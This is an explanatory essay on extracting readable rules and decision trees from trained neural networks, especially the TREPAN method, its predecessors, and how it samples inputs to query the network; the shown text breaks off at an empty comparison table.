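# Converting neural networks into decision trees: the TREPAN method and its limits for recurrent networks

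## Why people wanted readable versions of neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. After training, it can sort new cases into classes, such as patients with heart disease and patients without it. Its answers are often accurate, but the numbers give a reader little idea of how it reaches them. Rule extraction is the part of machine learning that addresses this problem. Its methods take a trained network and produce a readable description that closely approximates the network's predictions. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin–Madison published one such method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN submits inputs to the network and fits a small decision tree to the answers.

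### Networks and trees

A network consists of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit holds a number, its activation. The input units take their activations from the case at hand, and every other unit adds up what reaches it. If unit j has activation a_j, and the connection from j to i has weight w_ij, then unit i receives

net_i = Σ_j w_ij a_j + θ_i

where θ_i is a constant called the bias. A transfer function turns this sum into the unit's own activation. One common choice is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1. The units between input and output are the hidden units. In a feedforward network the connections contain no loops, so activation passes from the inputs through the hidden units to the output once, and that single pass gives the answer. Training means changing the weights and biases until the outputs come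 close to the known answers for a set of examples. The usual procedure is backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how much each weight contributed to it.

Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), gives an example small enough to check by hand. Five inputs, each 0 or 1, feed one output unit through the weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The bias is −9, and the output is on when the total exceeds zero. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the total is at least 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 whatever the other two inputs are, so the output is on. Three if-then rules describe this network completely: the output is on if inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on, or if 1 and 2 are on and 5 is off, or if 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off.

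A recurrent network has loops. It reads a sequence one item at a time, and the activations of its hidden units after each step become extra input at the next. This vector of activations, called the hidden state, holds whatever the network retains of earlier inputs. As Shavlik (1992) describes in *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, the output therefore depends on both the current input and this state, and the network has to compute its next state as well as its output at every step.

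A single unit can show this. Suppose it reads a string of 0s and 1s one digit x_t at a time, starting from h_0 = 0, and its activation h_t is 1 when x_t + h_(t−1) exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On the string 0, 1, 0, its activations are 0, 1, 1. The first and third inputs are identical, but the outputs differ because by the third step the hidden state records that the unit has already read a 1.

A decision tree is easier to read. Each internal node holds a test, each branch from it stands for one outcome, and each leaf holds a class. Craven illustrates the idea with a made-up tree for heart disease. The top node tests the result of a resting electrocardiogram, which has three possible values. One branch leads to a node that tests whether cholesterol is above 200, another to a node that tests the patient's sex, and the third to a leaf. The tree has five leaves, each marked "disease" or "okay".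 To classify a patient, one starts at the top and follows the matching branches to a leaf. The path explains the classification because it lists the only facts about the patient that affected it.

### Why the weights are hard to read

Rules are easy to read off Craven's five-input network because its inputs connect directly to its output. A positive weight always pushes the output towards "on" and a negative weight towards "off". But such networks can represent only linear boundaries between classes. More complicated boundaries need hidden units, and then the sign of a weight no longer reliably shows how an input affects the output.

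A network with two hidden units can turn its output on only when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is on. The first hidden unit is on when a + b exceeds 0.5, the second is on when a + b exceeds 1.5, and the output is on when the first minus the second exceeds 0.5. Switching a on turns the output on if b is off, but turns it off if b is on. One cannot see this from the weights leading out of a, which are both positive, without working through the two hidden units and combining the results. Craven makes the general point that in a network with hidden units, one usually cannot determine the effect of a feature in isolation, because the values of other features may change it.

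Reading a network with two hidden units takes a minute. Craven wrote that a typical network of his day had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. No single one is hard to understand, but there are too many for a reader to make sense of the whole network.

Individual hidden units are often hard to interpret because many networks learn distributed representations. In these, a pattern of activation across many hidden units encodes one meaningful feature, and each unit helps encode many features. Even after tracing every weight that leads into a unit, a person may be unable to match it to a concept from the problem, such as "high blood pressure in a young patient".

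### Why the question came up around 1990

Machine learning researchers in the 1980s had programs they could read. Expert systems applied if-then rules that came from human specialists, and several programs learned rules of that form from data. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) reported a program whose learned rules, written in a logical notation meant for its users, performed as well as human experts in three areas of medicine. Ryszard Michalski had already made readability a requirement in his 1983 comprehensibility postulate, which Craven takes as a starting point. Under this postulate, machine learning must produce symbolic descriptions that resemble, in meaning and structure, what a human specialist would write after studying the same cases. A reader should be able to grasp each component as a single chunk and put it directly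 into ordinary language.

Networks failed this standard completely. That would have mattered little if they had also been less accurate than decision trees, but early comparisons did not settle whether they were. *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* (Mooney et al., 1989) found that ID3, a decision-tree learner, and a network trained by backpropagation classified new examples about equally well, but that the network was much slower. An extended version, *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms* (Shavlik, Mooney and Towell, 1991), covered soybean diseases, chess endgames, hearing disorders, heart disease and the pronunciation of English words. Backpropagation was significantly better than ID3 on the soybean and heart data and roughly level with it on the rest. Its average accuracy was 82.2%, against 78.5% for ID3, but it took about 150 times as long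 to train, averaging 15,100 seconds against 98.

That is a modest advantage for a lot of computing, and other groups' results were mixed too. Shavlik and colleagues cite one comparison on four data sets in which the tree learner and the network each did better on two. But on some problems the gap was wide. The best-known case was recognizing promoters, short stretches of DNA that mark where the reading of a gene begins. On 106 sequences, backpropagation reached 92% accuracy and ID3 only 82%.

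Shavlik and colleagues thought the most convincing explanation for the network's advantage over decision trees was the form of the concept. A promoter works if enough chemical bonds can form between the DNA and a protein, at any of several sites. Suppose any three of five sites are enough. A single network unit can express this rule with five equal weights and a suitable bias, but a tree that tests one site at a time has to spell out the combinations of three sites, of which there are ten. This suggested that a tree with a better kind of test might close some of the gap.

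Comparisons of neural networks and decision trees had given inconsistent results, but by 1992 Shavlik judged networks at least comparable in accuracy, even on tasks that seemed to suit symbolic methods. Networks were therefore accurate enough for their unreadable weights to be a practical problem. Towell and Shavlik argued that it is hard to trust a network that cannot explain its decisions, and hard to apply what it has learned to a related problem. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might not reach their full potential without some ability to explain themselves. Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, wrote that people who searched databases for patterns seldom used networks because the models were incomprehensible and took a long time to train. Baron's survey, *Knowledge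 Extraction From Neural Networks*, describes researchers trying to extract from these "black boxes" something like the rules of an expert system.

Craven's thesis describes several uses for a readable model. Users of a system that people must trust, such as one for medical diagnosis, want to see how it reaches its decisions before they rely on it. A readable model can also lead to discoveries, because the network may have learned a relationship in the data whose importance no one had recognised, and scientists can examine that relationship only in readable form. Sometimes users need an explanation of only one classification, such as one patient's diagnosis. A readable model can also show developers how to describe the examples better, which matters because the choice of features has a large effect on accuracy.

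The last of his reasons was refinement, as in work on a biological theory of promoters. Biologists had a partial theory, which researchers wrote down as a handful of rules. Towell and Shavlik built those rules into the starting weights of a network, trained the network on examples, and then extracted rules again. Without extracting the rules, the biologists would have had a more accurate network but no way to see which parts of their theory the training had changed.

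Craven does not rank these uses, but they have different requirements. A description that explains a single case only has to be accurate for similar cases, whereas one used for validation has to be accurate wherever the system might go wrong. In discovery, the network is only a means of finding a relationship, and the scientist cares whether that relationship holds in the world.

### Why not train a tree in the first place?

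A tree learner can produce a readable model directly from the data, without a network. Craven's reason for still using a network is that every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some models over others, and a network's bias fits some problems better. The promoter data are one example. On all four data sets Craven and Shavlik used to test TREPAN, networks were more accurate than C4.5, the successor to ID3, by 3 to 13.5 percentage points.

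Extracting a tree from a trained network can produce a better tree than learning one directly from the data. A tree learner chooses each test using only the training examples that reach that point in the tree. Each branching leaves fewer examples, so the lower tests rest on very little evidence. A trained network can label as many further examples as needed, which gives the extraction method more evidence for choosing those tests. Craven and Shavlik found that their extracted trees outperformed trees learned directly from the data, which is consistent with this explanation. However, if the network's behaviour does not fit into a small tree, the extracted tree must either be larger or describe the network inaccurately, which leaves the use of extracting one in doubt.

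Craven also points to tasks for which the tree learners of the time were unsuitable. In Q-learning, which learns by trial and reward, the learner has to represent a continuous function and update it after every example, and few if any symbolic methods could do both. Prediction over sequences was another such task. Recurrent networks keep information from one time step to the next, which Craven says few if any symbolic learners can do. This ability is a good reason to use a recurrent network, but it also makes the network awkward to convert into a tree, because a tree keeps nothing from one input to the next.

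A hospital that already uses a neural network also wants to know how that network classifies patients. A decision tree trained separately on the same patient data wouldn't explain this, even if it were just as accurate, because it may use quite different features.

### The task and its four criteria

Craven defines the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description of what the network has learned that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Under this definition, a method may inspect or ignore the network's weights and hidden units, as long as the description matches what the network predicts. TREPAN makes heavy use of the training data.

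He then sets four requirements for an extraction method. Experts in the subject should be able to understand the result (comprehensibility), and the description should model the network accurately (fidelity). The method should cope with networks that have many inputs, units and connections (scalability). It should also require no special training procedure and apply to networks with any wiring and any transfer function (generality).

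The first two criteria conflict, since a larger tree can follow the network more closely but is harder to read. Comprehensibility is also the harder of the two to measure. Shavlik listed how to measure it as an open question in 1992, and four years later Craven still used the number of parts in a tree as a stand-in. According to *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper that tests comprehension on human participants, definitions of machine learning in the 1990s tended to keep only accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not.

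Generality is the criterion that matters for recurrent networks, because "any wiring", read literally, includes loops. Craven's thesis nevertheless concentrates on feedforward classification networks, and Tickle, Andrews and colleagues observed in *Truth will come to light* (1998) that most extraction techniques up to then had done the same.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is easy to confuse with accuracy. Craven and Shavlik measure both on test examples held out from training. Accuracy is the percentage of these examples that a model classifies correctly. Fidelity is the percentage on which the tree gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right. The invented predictions below, for five patients, show how the two can differ.

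| Patient | Correct answer | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | disease | disease |
| 2 | disease | disease | disease | disease |
| 3 | okay | okay | okay | okay |
| 4 | okay | disease | disease | okay |
| 5 | disease | disease | disease | okay |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fidelity to the network | | | 100% | 60% |

The network and both trees are each right about four of the five patients. Tree A gives the same answer as the network for every patient, including the network's mistake about patient 4. Tree B gets patient 4 right and patient 5 wrong, so it disagrees with the network twice. Tree B is no worse than Tree A as a diagnostic tool, but it is a much worse account of the network because it does not reveal the error that someone validating the network would want to find.

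High fidelity limits how far the accuracies of a tree and a network can differ. One can be right where the other is wrong only on inputs where their answers differ, so the gap between their accuracies is at most 100% minus the fidelity. A tree with 95% fidelity to a network that is 90% accurate must be between 85% and 95% accurate on the same examples. But equal accuracy guarantees very little about fidelity, as Tree B shows.

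Measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which can be expensive to obtain in medicine or genetics. Measuring fidelity requires only the network's answers, each of which takes one pass through the network, so a researcher can measure it on any input, including made-up patient records.

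## Reading rules from the weights or querying the network

An extraction method can use the weights and hidden units inside the network, or it can submit inputs and record the class the network returns. Andrews and colleagues based the taxonomy in their 1995 survey on this difference. A decompositional method derives rules for each hidden and output unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines these rules until they connect the network's inputs to its output. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and derives rules that connect inputs to outputs directly. The survey also includes eclectic methods, which use information about the weights or hidden units to help a learner that works from the network's outputs.

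Thrun observed in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995) that most of the early methods worked on one unit at a time. This approach is appealing because a single unit is simple enough to describe exactly.

### The rules of a single unit

Craven's five-input network is a single unit of this kind. If its inputs are x1 to x5, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the output is on when

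6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 > 9

The fourth input has a weight of 0, so it appears in none of the unit's three rules. All three require x1 to be on, because without it the left side is at most 8. The first rule also requires x2 and x3 to be on, the second requires x2 on and x5 off, and the third requires x3 on and x5 off. Every condition is necessary. Without "x5 off", for example, the second rule would also cover the case with x1, x2 and x5 on and x3 off, where the left side is only 6.

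Each rule requires x1 to be on and a different pair of the conditions "x2 on, x3 on, x5 off" to hold. A single rule can therefore replace all three: the output is on if x1 is on and at least two of those conditions hold. This works because, when x1 is on and k of the conditions hold, the unit's net input is 4k − 7, which is positive when k is 2 or 3 and negative when k is 0 or 1.

The second half of this rule is an m-of-n test, usually written 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}. An input passes such a test when at least m of the test's n conditions hold. This is the same as joining the conditions with "and" when m equals n, and with "or" when m is 1.

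M-of-n tests save more space when the list of conditions is longer. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) uses an artificial problem in which an example belongs to the class when exactly two of six conditions hold. Ordinary notation needs 15 rules, each with six conditions. A single rule with two m-of-n tests can replace them, requiring "at least two of the six conditions hold" to be true and "at least three of the six conditions hold" to be false.

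### Why searching for rules is expensive

Nobody can find the rules of a larger network by inspection, so the early methods searched for them. Most looked for conjunctive rules, which join their conditions with "and". With n on-off inputs, such a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. That makes 3^n possible rules, or 243 for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20.

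For a single unit, the signs of the weights reduce this number. A rule for "on" never needs to require a positively weighted input to be off or a negatively weighted one to be on. Each input then appears in one form or not at all, which leaves 2^n rules, or about a million for 20 inputs. The sizes of the weights can shorten the search further. In Craven's unit, x1 has the largest weight, so once a search finds that x1 alone cannot guarantee "on", it can skip every other rule with a single condition.

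The number of rules still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Towell and Shavlik's promoter network had 228. The shortcut based on the signs of the weights also fails when there are hidden units between the inputs and the output, so the search space for the whole network is again 3^n.

### Testing a rule against the whole network

Saito and Nakano, in *Medical Diagnostic Expert System Based on PDP Model* (1988), searched for rules that directly related a network's inputs to its outputs. They capped the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations of conditions that occurred in the training data. With 20 inputs and at most four conditions, the cap alone reduces the number of possible rules from 3.5 billion to 87,441.

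They tested each candidate rule with two passes through the network. In the first, they switched on only the inputs that the rule required to be on. In the second, they also switched on the inputs that the rule required to be off. They accepted the rule if the network predicted the rule's class in the first pass but not in the second.

That is little evidence for a rule that may cover thousands of inputs, and Craven gives an example of how it can mislead. Suppose a network predicts the class when x1 is on and x2, x3 and x4 are all off, but the search allows only two "off" conditions. The rule "x1 on, x2 and x3 off" can pass both tests because x4 is off in both. But the rule also covers inputs with x4 on, for which the network may give a different answer. The method therefore assumes that short rules are enough, and it can accept false rules when they are not. It also assumes on-off inputs,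 and Craven lists sigmoid hidden units (units with an S-shaped transfer function such as the logistic) among its requirements. Even with short rules, the output was hard to read. According to Towell and Shavlik, Saito and Nakano allowed four conditions per rule and got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

Gallant (1993) also limited the length of rules, but he replaced the two trial inputs with a calculation that covers every input the rule applies to. The calculation fixes the inputs that the rule mentions and lets each of the others take any possible value. In Craven's unit, the rule "x1 and x2 on, x5 off" leaves x3 and x4 unspecified. The net input then lies between 1 and 5, so it is always positive and the rule is valid. Without the condition on x5, the interval runs from −3 to 5 and the method rejects the rule. In a network with several layers, the method computes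 an interval for each hidden unit and uses those intervals to compute one for the output.

This procedure never accepts a false rule, but it can reject true ones because it assumes that the hidden units vary independently of each other. For example, a network might have one input, a, and two logistic hidden units with net inputs of 10a − 5 and 5 − 10a. The two activations always add up to 1, so if the output is on whenever their sum exceeds 0.5, it is always on. But each activation taken separately can lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.99, so Gallant's calculation allows a sum as low as 0.01 and cannot confirm that the output is always on. It can confirm only narrower rules, such as one for a = 0 and another for a = 1.

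Thrun improved on this with validity interval analysis, which can also reason backwards from the output. To test a rule, the method assumes that the rule is false, meaning that an input satisfies the conditions but the network gives some other class. It then goes forwards and backwards through the layers and narrows the range of activations each unit could have under this assumption. It does this with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If any unit's range becomes empty, the assumption was impossible and the rule is proven.

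Suppose the output of the small network above is off. The two hidden activations then add up to at most 0.5, so neither can exceed 0.5. This requires a to be at most 0.5 for the first unit and at least 0.5 for the second, so a must be 0.5. But then both activations are exactly 0.5 and their sum is 1, which is a contradiction. The output is therefore always on, a rule that the backward step finds and Gallant's method misses.

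Thrun's method requires a continuous, monotonic transfer function. Otherwise an interval for a unit's activation would not correspond to a single interval for its net input, and the backward step would fail. The method works regardless of how the network was trained, and Thrun noted that it could also handle recurrent networks, though he did not test it on any. Its main weakness is that it analyzes one layer of weights at a time, so it ignores some of the dependencies between hidden activations and can still miss correct rules in larger networks. It is also slow, since every test requires many rounds of linear programming.

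Thrun tried it on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. He wanted rules that separated safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into the table. He started each rule from a single position and widened the permitted range of each angle as long as he could still prove the rule with the analysis. Some rules were very general. One guaranteed safety whenever the second joint angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and covered 17.1% of all joint positions. But the rules became increasingly specific near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions.

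| Number of rules | Share of joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The 10,000 rules were too many for a person to read, and they still left out about a sixth of the positions. Each rule was provably true of the network, but the boundary was curved, and no finite number of rules of this kind can completely cover the space on both sides of it. Thrun doubted that any technique would ever turn arbitrary networks into rule sets that were both accurate and compact.

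Gallant's and Thrun's methods are hard to place in the taxonomy because they look for rules that connect inputs to outputs, as a pedagogical method does, but need all the network's weights to test a rule.

### Reading rules one unit at a time

Decompositional methods avoid searching over the whole network by treating each hidden and output unit like Craven's example. This works if every unit is always almost fully on or almost fully off, because each connection then carries either its whole weight or nothing. Towell and Shavlik assumed this, and noted that most extraction methods did too. They also started from networks whose units and initial weights came from rules written by experts, as in the promoter work. They assumed that training roughly preserved each unit's meaning, so that the unit for "minus 35", one of the two sites where a protein binds to a promoter, still stood for that site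 afterwards.

They first wrote a program that searched each unit for sets of connections strong enough to turn it on. For promoters, it produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, even with a limit on the number of rules per unit. Many of the rules were variations on an m-of-n test, which gave them the idea for a different approach.

The MofN method treats connections with similar weights as interchangeable. It groups the connections into each unit by weight and gives every connection in a group the group's average weight. It then removes groups that don't affect whether the unit is on, and retrains the biases to compensate for the changes. Finally, it writes a rule for each unit and simplifies the rule where possible.

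One of their examples is a unit with seven connections, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. Two active heavy connections total 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on. One heavy connection and all four light ones total only 10.5, which is not enough. The light connections therefore never make a difference, and the unit's rule is 2-of-3 over the heavy connections. The method finds this rule by comparing two groups instead of searching over seven connections.

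Towell and Shavlik also tested the method on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of a DNA sequence. The MofN rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, against 86% for the rules from the earlier search program. However, they agreed with it on only 31% of the examples that the network got wrong, so they were a poor guide to its mistakes. On new examples, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network, although the difference was not statistically significant. Towell and Shavlik's explanation was that extraction removes small weights that the network has fitted to chance patterns in the training data. This helps if the goal is better rules about DNA, but a hospital checking a diagnostic network would want to see which chance patterns it had learned.

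The method works poorly when its assumptions fail. If the weights don't form groups, averaging them changes what the unit computes. Networks that start from expert rules tend to keep their weights in groups, but ordinary networks may not, so Craven and Shavlik had to add a term to the training procedure to use the method on them. If the expert rules lack a concept that the task requires, training may repurpose an existing unit to represent it, making the unit's original label misleading. If a unit often takes middling values, an on-off rule misrepresents its output. Thrun warned that such errors can accumulate from layer to layer in deep networks.

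Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, dealt with some of these problems by simplifying the network before reading it. During training, their method pushes weights towards zero and repeatedly prunes connections. It then runs the training data through the network and groups each hidden unit's activations into a few discrete values, so a unit may have several levels rather than only "on" and "off". After retraining the network to compensate for this rounding, it extracts rules for each unit. They reported that the rules were about as accurate as decision trees, and similar in number and length.

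This depends on the network staying accurate after pruning. If a hidden unit still has many inputs, its rules remain long and numerous. For such units, Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, proposed training a new, smaller network with one output for each of the unit's discrete values. The method prunes that network too, and repeats the process until every hidden unit has few inputs. A few discrete values also can't represent a unit well if its activations spread evenly over their range. Craven pointed out that Setiono and Liu had shown concise rules only for networks with few hidden units.

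Craven had a more basic objection to methods that control the training. People choose a network because its inductive bias suits their problem, and a network with a special architecture or training procedure is likely to have a different bias. Its rules may be readable, but they don't explain the network the user wanted to understand. The objection is strongest when a network is already in use, since pruning and retraining it produces a different network. It matters less to someone who only wants good rules about promoters, from any network.

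Describing each unit separately also scales badly, because a larger network has more units and therefore more rules, even if the function it computes is no more complicated. When a network uses distributed representations, rules about one hidden unit may mean nothing to an expert. Craven found that the most general methods, such as Thrun's, tended to scale worst, while the efficient ones worked only on particular kinds of network.

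### From searching to learning

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) treated rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search through possible rules. The learner had to learn the function that the network computes, and it could query the network as well as use the training examples. They wrote versions for conjunctive and m-of-n rules and reported that the approach was more efficient than conventional search.

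The conjunctive version starts from one example and drops conditions from it. In Craven's unit, the input with x1, x2 and x3 on and x4 and x5 off turns the output on. Treated as a rule with five conditions, this input covers only itself. The learner drops the condition on x4 and the rule still holds. It can then drop x3 too, since x1 and x2 are enough while x5 is off. It cannot drop the other three conditions, so it keeps "x1 and x2 on, x5 off", the second of the three rules found earlier. This takes five checks, one per condition, although there are 243 possible rules. Further examples lead to the other two rules.

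Each check is a subset query, one of several kinds of query that Angluin studied in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). A subset query tests whether every input that satisfies a given rule belongs to the class, while a membership query returns only the class of one complete input. A "yes" to a subset query gives the learner far more information, because it establishes the class of all the inputs that the rule covers.

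A network can only classify one input at a time, so it cannot answer a subset query directly. If a rule leaves 20 on-off inputs open, checking every case takes about a million passes, and for inputs such as age or blood pressure no finite number is enough. The alternative is to prove the answer from the weights, and Thrun suggested doing this by combining his interval analysis with Craven and Shavlik's learner. The method then again depends on the transfer functions, requires heavy computation, and may fail to confirm a rule that is true.

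A membership query needs one pass through the network and always gets a definite answer. The learner doesn't have to know the network's weights, layers or transfer functions. Craven attributes TREPAN's generality to membership queries, and he notes that the same procedure works on classifiers that are not neural networks, such as a committee of models that vote.

Trees suit this kind of query because a tree learner needs only a set of inputs and their classes to choose a test or label a leaf. It never has to prove that a statement holds for every input. Conjunctive rules had also proved a poor way to describe networks, because the descriptions were often very large and hard to understand. Craven's evidence for this includes the 1994 experiments and those of Thrun and of Saito and Nakano. None of the earlier methods gave users a controlled way to trade fidelity for a shorter description, whereas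 users can stop growing a tree at any size. A tree can also use M-of-n tests at its internal nodes.

A rule that passes Thrun's analysis is true of the network for every input it covers. Craven and Shavlik gave up this guarantee by using membership queries, because a tree built from them rests on a sample and may be wrong about inputs outside it.

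## Choosing the inputs on which to query the network

TREPAN builds its tree from a sample of inputs, so the tree depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. It starts with the training examples, replacing each one's recorded class with the class the network predicts. Few of these examples reach the lower nodes of the tree, so TREPAN generates additional inputs there.

### Why the training examples run short

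The heart-disease data cover 303 patients. Each round of ten-fold cross-validation trains on nine tenths of them, about 273, and tests on the rest. If every test in the tree splits the patients evenly, an ordinary tree learner chooses the top test using 273 patients, each second-level test using about 136, and each fifth-level test using about 17. With 13 features and many possible thresholds, some test will probably separate 17 patients neatly by class just by luck.

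Craven and Shavlik required TREPAN to have at least 1,000 inputs at a node before choosing a test. In his thesis, Craven raised the minimum to 10,000 and also applied it to choosing the class of a leaf. If too few training examples reach a node, TREPAN draws artificial inputs to make up the difference and has the network classify them. At the node with 17 patients, it adds 9,983 artificial ones. Even at the top of the tree, more than 97% of the sample is artificial, so a tree for the heart network largely describes how the network classifies artificial patients.

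An artificial input is useful at a node only if it would reach that node, so the tests higher up constrain which inputs TREPAN can draw. Below the branch "cholesterol above 200", for example, it must not draw a patient whose cholesterol is 180.

### Where the inputs can come from

The simplest method is to sample uniformly from all inputs that meet the constraints. For example, the heart data include the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination, from 0 to 3. Uniform sampling gives each number to a quarter of the artificial patients, even if it is rare among real ones. Craven considers this reasonable if the tree is meant to match the network equally well everywhere. But he expected that in many problems no small tree could do that, so he wanted TREPAN to use its few nodes where real inputs are common. The same choice arises for surrogates in general. According to *Trustworthy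 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), there are alternatives between complete fidelity over the whole feature space and fidelity on a finite set of points.

Concentrating queries on common inputs is a drawback when checking a network for dangerous mistakes. Few of the queries represent unusual patients, so the tree can miss an error that affects only them.

Unlabelled real examples are another source of inputs. Molecular biologists have large amounts of uncharacterized DNA sequence, and a robot can save its sensor readings as it moves around. Such data cannot train a classifier directly, but the network can label them. They also contain realistic combinations of features, which a sampler might get wrong. Real examples have a theoretical advantage too, because in the standard model of learning from examples, the guarantees about a learned tree's error hold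 only if the examples come from the actual distribution. TREPAN's artificial inputs come from an estimate of that distribution. However, as with training examples, fewer real examples reach the nodes further down the tree. Getting 10,000 at a node that one input in 16 reaches requires 160,000.

For some tasks, a simulator can produce as many realistic inputs as needed. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that Crites and Barto had trained to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. He ran the network for 30 simulated hours and saved 16,623 situations, all from periods with only downward traffic, along with the network's decisions. These became TREPAN's training set. The resulting tree agreed with the network about 89% of the time on new downward traffic, and slightly more often on two patterns that included upward traffic. Building such a simulator requires already understanding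 how the system behaves, which is rarely possible for patients.

By default, TREPAN estimates the distribution of the data from the training examples and draws artificial inputs from that estimate, which Craven calls an instance model. Generated data are still common in this kind of work. *ReasonX* (2026), for example, describes methods that train surrogate trees on plausible inputs, such as ones close to the case being explained.

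### The default model

The instance model treats each feature separately. For a discrete feature, it uses the frequencies in the training data. If 68% of the patients are men, each artificial patient is a man with probability 0.68.

For a continuous feature, such as age, it uses a kernel density estimate. This places a small bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves:

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_j 1/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−(x − μ_j)²/(2σ²))

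Here m is the number of training examples, μ_j is the feature's value in example j, and σ is the width of each curve. When there are no constraints on the feature, TREPAN draws a value from this distribution by picking a training example at random and adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to its value. If constraints limit the feature to a range, TREPAN adjusts the procedure so that the result falls inside it.

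TREPAN sets σ to 1/√m, so the curves become narrower as the number of examples, m, grows. The width is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000, whatever units the feature is measured in. A width of 0.1 is substantial for a feature that runs from 0 to 1, but for cholesterol in its usual units, sampling with that width would do little more than repeat the recorded values. The rule therefore makes sense only when the features have similar scales.

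A single bell curve is simpler but fits badly when a feature's values form two separate clusters, because it puts many artificial inputs in the gap between them. John and Langley (1995), in *Estimating Continuous Distributions in Bayesian Classifiers*, compared single bell curves with kernel estimates in a classifier that, like TREPAN, models each feature separately. Kernel estimates greatly reduced the classifier's errors on several data sets. This supports TREPAN's use of them, though John and Langley used them to classify examples, not to generate them.

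Estimating each feature's distribution more accurately does not prevent unrealistic combinations of features. Suppose that half of 100 patients are men, and that ten of the women are pregnant. The model draws sex and pregnancy independently, so 5% of its artificial patients are pregnant men. The network will classify them like any other input, and TREPAN will fit the tree to those classifications.

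### Re-estimating the model at a node

TREPAN tries to reduce this problem by re-estimating the model at lower nodes, using only the training examples that reach them. If the tree has tested sex, the examples on the men's branch include no pregnancies, so a model estimated there will not generate any. Local models can capture dependence only on features that the tree has tested higher up. If two features depend on each other and the path has tested neither, the model still draws them independently.

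A local model is built from fewer examples than the one it replaces, so it may be worse. TREPAN uses statistical tests to decide whether to build one. For each feature that the path to the node does not already constrain, it compares the training examples at the node with those at the nearest node above that has its own model. For discrete features it uses a chi-squared test, which compares how often each value occurs in the two groups. For continuous features it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of the two groups that lie below x.

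When many features are tested, one will often differ significantly by chance. Craven therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall significance level, 0.10 in his case, by the number of tests. If there are 13 features and the path has tested only sex, TREPAN tests each of the other 12 at a level of about 0.008. If any of them differs significantly, TREPAN adopts the local model for all features.

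With 100 patients, this test's threshold is too high to remove the pregnant men. None of the 50 men is pregnant, compared with ten of all 100 patients, which gives a chi-squared value of 5.4, but the test requires about 9.6. Unless some other feature differs significantly, TREPAN keeps the model from the top of the tree, so 10% of the artificial patients on the men's branch are pregnant. With twice as many patients in the same proportions, the value doubles to 10.7 and TREPAN switches to the local model.

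### Drawing an input that reaches the node

Once TREPAN has a model, it must draw inputs that satisfy the tests on the path to a node. It can easily satisfy a test on one feature by restricting that feature's distribution. An m-of-n test is harder because many combinations of conditions can satisfy it. TREPAN handles both with the DrawInstance procedure, which Craven illustrates with two features, x1 and x2. x1 is uniform between 0 and 1, and x2 is true or false with equal probability. To reach the node in this example, an input must have x1 above 0.4 and pass the test 1-of-{x1 below 0.6, x2 true}.

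DrawInstance first applies the constraint on x1 alone, which leaves x1 uniform between 0.4 and 1. It then calculates the probability of each condition in the m-of-n test, which is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for x1 being below 0.6 and 1/2 for x2 being true. It picks one condition at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the first has a (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5 chance and the second 3/5. It makes the chosen condition true and draws the remaining values from their distributions. In Craven's run, it picks "x2 true" and then draws 0.65 for x1.

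For a general m-of-n test, DrawInstance keeps picking conditions to make true until it has m of them. For the branch where the test fails, it makes n − m + 1 conditions false. TREPAN also forbids two m-of-n tests on the same path from using the same feature, because finding an input that satisfies all the tests could otherwise become a hard search problem.

Craven's own example shows that this procedure does not draw from the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although he states that it does. DrawInstance can produce an input that meets both conditions in two ways. It can pick the condition on x1 and then draw x2 as true, with probability 2/5 × 1/2 = 1/5, or it can pick the condition on x2 and then draw x1 below 0.6, with probability 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. Both conditions therefore hold in 40% of its draws.

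Under the model itself, given that x1 is above 0.4, both conditions hold with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and at least one holds with probability 1 − 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Both conditions should therefore hold for (1/6)/(2/3), or 25%, of the inputs that pass the test.

| Conditions that hold | DrawInstance | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
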